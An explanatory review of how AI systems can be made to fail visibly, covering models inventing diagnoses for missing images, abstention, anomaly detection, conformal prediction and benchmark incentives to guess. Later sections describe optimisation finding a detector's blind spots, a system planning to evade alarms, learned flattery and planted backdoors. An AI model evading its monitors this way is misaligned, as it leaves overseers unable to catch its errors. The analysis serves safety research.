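# Making AI systems fail visibly through uncertainty, abstention and anomaly detection

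## Silent failures and the signals meant to reveal them

An AI system fails silently when it gives a wrong or unsafe output with no sign that anything is wrong. It fails loudly when the failure comes with a signal someone can act on, such as low confidence, a refusal to answer or an alarm. A loud failure is still a problem, but it gives a person or another program the chance to step in before the damage spreads.

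Ordinary software often fails visibly without being designed to. For example, a program that can't find the X-ray file it needs stops and prints an error. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, often answer as if they had the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them questions about images without supplying the images. Averaged over twenty subject areas, the models described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time, without expressing doubt. When the prompts included extra instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro was also asked for a diagnosis from missing medical images, 200 times for each type of image, and its common answers included melanoma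 and a heart attack needing emergency treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could therefore get much the same report as one whose photo arrived.

A smaller test of the same fault found it less often. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes work by Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, who collected about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with the image left out. About 82% of the responses failed loudly by declining because there was no image, and the other 18% failed silently by inventing a diagnosis. The two studies used different questions and overlapping families of models, so the gap between 60% and 18% probably comes largely from the set-up and doesn't establish a trend.

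Test scores don't expose the problem either. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when the images were removed, because the wording of the questions reveals so much about the answers.

It is harder to measure how common silent failure is in everyday use. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% as failing in some way. Of those failures, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, so a developer relying on complaints would have missed them. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed. These percentages describe the user's reaction, not the output itself, and most of the conversations were a single question and answer, which left users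 little room to complain. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Newer models given 2,000 of the same questions failed much less, but most of their remaining failures were still invisible.

### Four signals

The most familiar way to make bad outputs visible is to attach a confidence score to each output. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that reads eye scans for disease. A doctor would act differently on a 0.1% chance of disease than on a 30% chance, even though the program would classify neither scan as diseased. But calibration is a property of a batch of answers. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't be used to tell which answers are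 wrong. Scores can also lose their meaning on strange inputs. Rudner and Toner describe a zip-code reader given a page with a bug splattered across it. The reader has to divide a total score of one among the ten digits, so it can't output "none of the above".

With abstention, the signal is whether the system answers at all. It can decline, for instance by outputting "I don't know", or defer, passing the case to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of cases it handles itself. A system can always lower its error rate by covering less, so where to set the threshold for answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models on the missing-image problem. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained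 the models to decline unless the image was the proper one. Across ten base models, the rate of answers based on missing or wrong images fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. In four training runs of one model, however, it also declined on 3.5% to 25% of the proper images. Most of the remaining failures involved a genuine image of the right type that belonged to a different question, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Abstention misses any failure that its trigger doesn't detect, and here the trigger had trouble detecting mismatched images that looked normal.

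Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead checks the inputs, flagging those unlike the data on which developers trained or tested the system. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco that encounters snow in Boston in winter. OOD detection is clearly the easiest remedy for a missing image, since a simple check can detect that the file isn't there. But the other patient's X-ray looks like thousands of X-rays in the training data, so a detector that compares inputs with that data would have no basis for flagging it. OOD detection misses any error on a familiar kind of input, and it also flags unfamiliar inputs that the system would have handled well.

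Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2022, looks for anomalies in a model's internal computation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* contrasts it with ordinary anomaly detection, since a model can treat an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally. MAD starts from a trusted set of examples on which the developers believe the model behaved normally and for normal reasons. It then flags a new output if the model's internal computation produced it for some other reason, as when a diamond still appears on a vault's cameras only because a thief has tampered with them. The same method might catch a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes using the resulting signal to filter out anomalous cases or to start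 investigating them more closely.

Much of the appeal of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is that nobody has to understand the model's reasoning for it to work. However, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it does need a reliable way of dividing a network into separate mechanisms, and current methods can show which features are active but not which mechanisms are. MAD also can't detect errors produced by the model's normal mechanisms, however bad those errors are. Suppose a model normally answers X-ray questions by guessing from the wording and barely uses the picture, as the benchmark results suggest some models might. If the picture were missing, the model would still produce its answer in the usual way, so MAD would not flag it.

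### From detection to response

All four signals depend on something detecting the problem, a signal going out, and someone responding in time. Industrial engineers include all three steps in their definition of an alarm. exida's *Alarm Management* describes the standard they use for chemical plants and similar facilities, which defines an alarm as an audible or visible indication to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Under that definition, a limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm.

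*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows why that exclusion is there. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent, a language-model system that carries out about forty scheduled jobs and sends its results to a messaging app. When one component couldn't find a file it needed, it fell back to a cruder mode and logged the change. The failure had been detected, but nobody read the log entry for five days. In another incident, the monitoring script had been down for seven days, and its silence was easy to mistake for a sign that nothing was wrong. Wu later began breaking the system on purpose to see whether each check would fire, after finding 67 that had been testing nothing for months.

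Language models can also corrupt an error signal before it reaches a person. In the worst of Wu's cases, a logging bug put an error page into the text that a model was about to summarise. The model turned it into a fluent report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agent sent this to Wu as a routine news digest. The original error was explicit, and an ordinary program would have passed on the error code or crashed. Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests kept passing. Wu studied one system and included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the figures don't show what share of all faults are silent. They do suggest that a system can have many tests (this one had 4,286) and still miss silent failures.

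Timing matters most when no person reviews an output before the system acts on it. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) borrows from control engineering the question of whether anyone can detect a fault before it causes damage, then isolate and correct it. For an agent, the damage is whatever it does based on a wrong output. If the alarm sounds after the agent has sent a payment, it is useful only to investigators.

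### Thresholds, false alarms and rare failures

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it sets off an alarm. An anomaly score, for example, measures how unusual a case is. The catch rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because a detector's performance depends on the chosen threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't account for how rare bad cases are, which can determine whether an alarm is worth having.

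Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and a detector catches 99% of the bad ones with a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All outputs | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. The detector still separates good outputs from bad ones well, since any detector with these two rates has an AUROC of at least 0.98. Most alarms are false because good outputs outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even 1% of the good ones is far more than all the bad ones. Catching the hundredth bad output would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 1 in 10,000.

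Statisticians call the neglect of this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that detects intruders on computer networks. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate had to be as low as around 1 in 100,000 records for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Nobody had tested how network staff cope with false alarms, so Axelsson turned to studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. The third link of the chain then breaks, and the detector gives no protection even though it works as designed.

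The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when failures are common. If 18% of outputs are bad, as in Vohra's test, about 96% of the alarms are right. When failures are rare, the alarms are still useful because they narrow a million outputs down to about 10,000 that contain nearly all the bad ones. Having a human expert check those 10,000 would probably be too expensive. Another automated check might be affordable, but it would have to make different mistakes from the original detector.

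### Ignorance and optimisation

The bad outputs discussed so far have been accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without realising it, for example when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, such as by giving confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although it "knows" they are incorrect. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so even a bias instilled by training can count.

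For signals, it is more useful to distinguish failures of ignorance from failures that something has optimised to look right. The invented diagnosis seems to be a failure of ignorance. Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never teaches the model what to do about them. Nothing has shaped the false answer to get past a check. Flattery, by contrast, can result from optimisation. If it sways the people who rate answers during training without their noticing, training will favour answers that please them over answers that are right, even if no one, including the model, intended this.

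The distinction matters because a catch rate measured on random errors may not hold once training selects for errors the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 99% of bad outputs when the errors fall more or less at random. If a training process tries 1,000 bad outputs and discards every one that sets off the alarm, about ten survive, and the detector catches none of them. The process has found the detector's blind spots without any change to the detector. A system that could predict the alarm might do the same by planning, without further training.

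Security engineers have long had to assume an opponent of this sort. Axelsson mentions attackers who gradually teach an anomaly detector that their activity is normal, and old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. Good results on missing images, odd inputs and honest errors are therefore evidence that a method can reveal ignorance, but they may not carry over to failures under optimisation pressure. Such pressure comes from any training, selection or planning that favours outputs that don't set off the alarm. Shah and colleagues caution against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, since the system could learn to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop it.

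## When a system should answer, abstain or hand over: the theory

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the system has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This beats abstaining only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns (L = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. With no penalty it is zero, so the system might as well always guess. A system needs the value of L to apply this rule, so in open-rubric grading examiners announce the penalty in advance.

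The engineer C. K. Chow introduced the option of abstaining, now known as the reject option, in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the general relation between errors and rejections. In Chow's version, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty c, so the best rule is to reject a case when its chance of error exceeds c. This is the same rule as before if c = 1/(1 + L), so L = 9 means rejecting any case with more than a 10% chance of error.

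The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only estimates that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c = 0.2, a system choosing between two labels gives the likelier one whether its probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. That could help if a model overstates its confidence in one diagnosis and understates it in another.

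*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, which it calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A case is ambiguous if it is of a familiar kind but the evidence doesn't settle it, such as a mole that could be harmless or malignant. A case is novel if it is unlike the training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well, but it handles novelty only if the model's estimate of p drops on unfamiliar inputs, which may not happen when, for example, a zip-code reader scans a squashed bug.

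### Coverage and selective risk

In practice, people often can't assign a value to L. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of setting the costs for an autopilot that can disengage and alert the driver. An alternative is to choose an acceptable error rate and let the system answer as many cases as it can without exceeding it. This requires measuring coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

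Suppose a system makes ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and numbers 7, 9 and 10 are wrong. The system answers the top few and abstains on the rest. The table shows what happens as it answers fewer, along with the total score for three values of L.

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 3 | 30% | 4 | −2 | −20 |
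| 90% | 7 | 2 | 22.2% | 5 | 1 | −11 |
| 80% | 7 | 1 | 12.5% | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 70% | 6 | 1 | 14.3% | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here the system can avoid every error by answering only its six most confident cases, but it then also withholds one right answer, number 8. The risk rises slightly as coverage falls from 80% to 70% because that right answer ranks below a wrong one. The right prediction ranks higher in the other 20 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, so low confidence detects errors with an AUROC of about 0.95. The score columns show the effect of the penalty. At L = 3, answering all ten cases scores worse than answering none, even though 70% of the answers are right.

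Removing each further error usually takes more abstentions. As the threshold in Chow's rule is lowered, the system next abstains on the cases whose chance of error is right at the threshold. If that chance is 50%, two abstentions remove one error on average. When the threshold is down to 10%, it takes ten. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains Chow's general result that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold.

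The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the predictions, so the table would be identical if the model had reported half the confidence for each one. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this fact to need only scores that rank cases sensibly, and they note that some researchers object to treating a neural network's output scores as probabilities. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved more generally that the same form of strategy is best whether a developer wants to minimise total cost, maximise coverage at a given risk or minimise risk at a given coverage. The system should answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above (cases exactly on the threshold may need a coin flip). Any score that orders cases by expected loss is enough to build this strategy, and only the threshold differs between the three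 goals.

Calibration matters when someone sets that threshold from costs. Suppose L = 9 and the model behind the table reports confidences between 91% and 99% for its ten predictions. All ten exceed the 90% threshold, so the system answers everything and scores −20, although a higher cut-off would have earned 6 points with the same ranking. Calibration isn't enough on its own either, because the calibrated model that gives every answer 90% confidence can only abstain at random, which leaves its selective risk at 10% whatever its coverage.

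With enough labelled test cases, a developer can ignore the stated confidences and choose the threshold by measuring the risk. Ten cases are far too few. If a system gets six answers out of six right, its true error rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and it takes about 300 right answers in a row to bring that limit below 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method tries a series of thresholds and computes, for each, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the mistakes observed. It makes this bound stricter to allow for having tried several thresholds. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong about 6.5% of the time, and asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% certainty. On fresh images, the system answered 79% of cases and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only for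 new cases from the same source as the test cases.

### Handing a case to a person

The abstention rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But if the system declines to read a patient's scan, the patient still needs a diagnosis, and the result depends on who makes it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the expected loss of the person who takes over. They proved that the ordinary reject option is the special case in which this person does equally well on every example.

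*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is for the system to defer when the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on the case. The system's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to defer. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the model should decide them. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is above 75%. If it has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has a 50% chance, it will hand over the case, making an error more likely. It will also keep a case where it has a 95% chance of being right, even if the doctor's chance is 99%.

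A more realistic version adds a penalty for consulting the person, since reviewers' time is limited. The doctor's four-point advantage might then be too small to justify a consultation. The penalty for errors still matters if the decision can wait. In the 60% and 50% example with L = 3, neither the model nor the doctor reaches the 75% threshold, so ordering another test is probably better than accepting either opinion.

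The hard part is estimating the person's chance of being right. Mozannar and Sontag assume the developer has records of the person's past decisions and the correct answers. The person may also have information that the model lacks, for instance from examining the patient, so the system has to predict how useful that information will be without access to it.

A system can decide when to defer by comparing the confidence of two separately trained models, one that does the task and one that predicts when the expert is right. This works when both models are flexible enough to learn their tasks perfectly. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which it fails because the first model is too simple. Their data contain two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly but has no such advantage in the smaller one. A straight line can separate the two classes only in the smaller group. A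 model restricted to straight lines and trained on both groups fits neither. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and defer on the larger one.

To allow this, they train answering and deferring together. The network gets one extra output, "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer on each example, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the best rule. The method needs little extra computation, since only the last layer and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) change.

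Because the trained model in the two-group example specialises, it is useful only on the smaller group. If the expert is unavailable and someone uses the model's answers for the larger group, those answers could be very poor. The division of labour also depends on the expert's particular strengths, so it can go wrong when a different person takes over. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary while the system is learning. The expert's biases matter too. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

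### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of choosing between one answer and none. The user picks an error rate α, and the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The procedure is short, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For a model that diagnoses skin photos, with α = 10%, it goes as follows:

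1. Set aside some labelled cases that played no part in training, say 99 photos with known diagnoses. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each photo a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and pick the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 photos it is the 90th. Suppose this score is 0.85.
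4. For a new photo, include every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives melanoma 55%, a harmless mole 35% and every other diagnosis less than 15%, the set contains melanoma and a harmless mole. A set with one member works like an ordinary answer, while a larger set signals that the photo needs another look.

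The guarantee follows from counting. If the new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The set misses the correct diagnosis only if that score lands in one of the top ten places, which happens 10% of the time. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be any good. A poor model simply produces large sets, and a useless one produces sets that are close to a random selection of diagnoses. (Statisticians call the 90% figure "coverage", which has nothing to do with the share of cases that a system answers.)

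The argument needs exchangeability, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Informally, every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case must be equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and it may not hold for the ones where the system seems sure. Suppose the system processes 1,000 photos and produces a single diagnosis for 200 of them. The guarantee allows about 100 misses. If all 100 fell among those 200, half of the single diagnoses would be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. Answering whenever the set has one member therefore doesn't control selective risk. To control it, the developer has to measure errors among the accepted answers, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

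The misses can also fall on one group of people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B, they still contain it exactly 90% of the time overall. Developers can fix this by calibrating separately for each group, if they know which groups matter and have enough data on each. No method can give the same guarantee for every possible input without further assumptions. The 90% figure also varies by chance with the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the true figure for a particular system is typically between 88% and 92%.

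A shift in the population can turn a weakness on one group into an overall failure. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a developer who calibrates a system for reading MRI scans on equal numbers of infants and adults, then uses it where 95% of patients are adults. Suppose its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of infants and 82% of adults. That averages 90% on the calibration data but only about 83% in use. If the developer knows how the mix has changed, and the relationship between scans and diagnoses has stayed the same, giving more weight to the adult calibration cases restores the guarantee. If the data change gradually in an unknown way, giving more weight to recent cases limits the damage, but the guarantee still weakens depending on the size of the drift, which nobody knows exactly.

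Rudner and Toner consider this the method's main disadvantage. They argue that the standard assumptions would fail in all the applications where people most want better measures of uncertainty, and that the failure is often impossible to detect. This seems right for an unfamiliar hospital or a snowy road, but the objection is weaker where developers can keep collecting new labelled cases. Optimisation pressure also breaks the assumption. If a training process keeps only the outputs that pass the threshold, those outputs are no longer a random draw from the same source as the calibration data.

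Conformal methods can also set the threshold for an anomaly alarm. In Angelopoulos and Bates's version, the developer computes anomaly scores for a set of normal cases and picks the threshold from the sorted list in the same way. The false alarm rate on new normal cases is then at most α. The catch rate has no such guarantee and depends on how well the score separates bad cases from normal ones. Lower false alarm rates also require more data. A rate of 1 in 10,000, which a detector may need if bad outputs are rare, requires at least 9,999 normal examples. With fewer, the procedure sets the threshold at infinity and the alarm never sounds.

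### Extensions to language models

A language model can word an answer in many ways, so listing every acceptable answer is impractical. One solution is to apply the method to individual claims instead. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on 2024 work by Mohri and Hashimoto, the system splits a long answer into claims, gives each an uncertainty score and deletes those that score above a threshold. The remaining claims serve as the prediction set. To choose the threshold, the developer needs calibration questions with reference answers and a way to judge whether a reference supports a claim. If another model does the judging, the guarantee covers only what that model accepts as supported, so its mistakes can let false claims through more often than the stated rate. Deletion can also leave very little of the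 answer, and if no claims remain, the system has in effect abstained.

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal methods to a model's reasoning to detect questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Models often remark on the missing information while working through such a question, then answer anyway. The researchers compiled 102 phrases that tend to appear in these cases, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), their conformal method measures how densely the phrases have occurred so far. It records the highest density reached on each of a set of answerable calibration questions and takes a threshold from the sorted list of these maxima. If the density on a new question exceeds the threshold, the system stops the model and can reply "I don't know" or ask for clarification.

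The calibration needs no examples of unanswerable questions, which helps in practice because users can leave out information in many ways. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, in that the system will interrupt at most a chosen share of answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions it catches has to be measured by experiment. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems rarely satisfy exchangeability, so they tested their methods on questions that differed from the calibration set.

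Other methods use the model's probabilities for the next token. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes one by Xu and Lu from 2025, whose conformal score is the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) try to give the decision to abstain itself a rigorous statistical basis. Exchangeability is hard to justify for all of this work, because what a user asks next often depends on the model's last answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* tunes its threshold on held-out questions, as conformal methods do, but claims no conformal guarantee for the error rate among the questions the model answers.

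## Why training and grading teach language models to guess

A system that loses nothing for a wrong answer should always guess, and most of the tests that developers use to compare language models take nothing off for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently produce plausible falsehoods. One of their examples is the question of what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different answer, and all three were wrong. (One right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

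The article, published in *Nature*, develops the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by the same four researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues). Three of them worked at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. They first explain why errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then ask why later training, which is supposed to remove those errors, hasn't done so.

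### Writing is at least as hard as checking

Suppose every statement in the training text is true. The model that comes out of pretraining, known as a base model, will usually still produce false ones. To show this, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a checker. A base model gives a probability to every possible text, so anyone can pick a cut-off and treat texts above it as valid and texts below it as errors. The checker then faces an imaginary test in which half the items are genuine statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. Let E be the number of plausible errors and V the number of valid statements, and set the cut-off at 1/E. The first theorem is then:

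error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The V/E term is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The δ term measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does.

The checker can wrongly accept a falsehood because the model gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1/E. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the checking error. The checker can also wrongly reject true statements because the model gives them too little probability. If δ is zero, the model must give statements below the cut-off as much total probability as real text does. Each true statement there has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they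 account for at most V/E, and the rest of the probability must be on falsehoods.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a model with no information about someone's birthday. If the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, each has probability 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The checker therefore rejects every date, including the correct one. Half the test examples are correct, so it misclassifies 50%. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The actual rate is 1 − 1/365.

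A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because real text is mostly not "I don't know" and δ is therefore very large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Training tends to find any adjustment that lowers the loss by scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together, and δ is zero when no such adjustment helps. A δ of zero is a much weaker property than calibration of stated confidence, since it concerns how often the model produces certain texts and applies at a single cut-off. Kalai and colleagues accept that a finished model that never hallucinates has to be badly calibrated in this sense. Such a model could still report its confidence accurately.

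### Facts without a pattern

The best-known result concerns facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

These errors can all come from birthdays the model never saw, even if it remembers every birthday it saw only once. The proof relies on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people not mentioned before. A model asked about people in the same proportions can only guess at those birthdays, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes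 hallucinations* also describes a model that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a date uniformly at random for everyone else. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

"At least 20%" leaves out some correction terms. With N training examples and a one-off share of s, the full result, which holds with 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

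E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, but about 18% with a hundred million. The slogan is therefore a good approximation for large bodies of text. It also assumes that each fact has only one possible wording, though Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several.

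Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem of guessing. A calibrated base model copies how often people abstain on a question, but the gaps in those people's knowledge differ from the model's.

The result fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. But it doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear more than once. Adam Kalai noted this mismatch in the abstract of an earlier talk, *When calibration goes awry*. The *Nature* article suggests that neural networks may be poor at storing references, much as a straight line is poor at separating the inside of a circle from the outside. This may well be right, and it is consistent with the first theorem, since a model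 that represents something badly will also misclassify it. But the theorem can't be used to predict which facts a network will store badly.

Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. According to the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models of this kind read text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. A better model can eliminate such errors, but no model can work out a birthday that is missing from its training text.

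The result about one-off facts extends a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala that didn't cover questions or abstention. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the older framework defines truth only by what the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. This objection applies less to the newer theorem, which allows any set of statements to count as errors as long as the training text contains none of them. A true statement missing from Wikipedia can therefore still be valid.

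### Tests that give nothing for abstaining

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. The preprint gives the example of a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

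If a test gives "I don't know" the same 0 points as a wrong answer, guessing gives a better expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. The newer GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on only 20.8%, because it abstained on the other 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it made more than three times as many errors. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56, though a model that never answered would beat both with a score of zero.

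The researchers checked how common such scoring is in ten benchmarks featured on four leaderboards in June 2025, including GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could well score lower than a partly invented answer.

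Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but they are prominent, and developers quote many of them when they release models. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not fix the problem, because a model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0% would have no calibration error.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to adopt open-rubric grading, which states the penalty for errors in the question. Giving 75% credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for errors and may be easier to understand. Some national exams for students have already used penalties. Stating the penalty matters because the right one depends on the use. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. A model tuned for one hidden penalty will do badly under another, but a model that can read the penalty could in principle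 do best under all of them. The researchers would rather change established benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, because leaderboards seldom include those tests.

### The SimpleQA experiment

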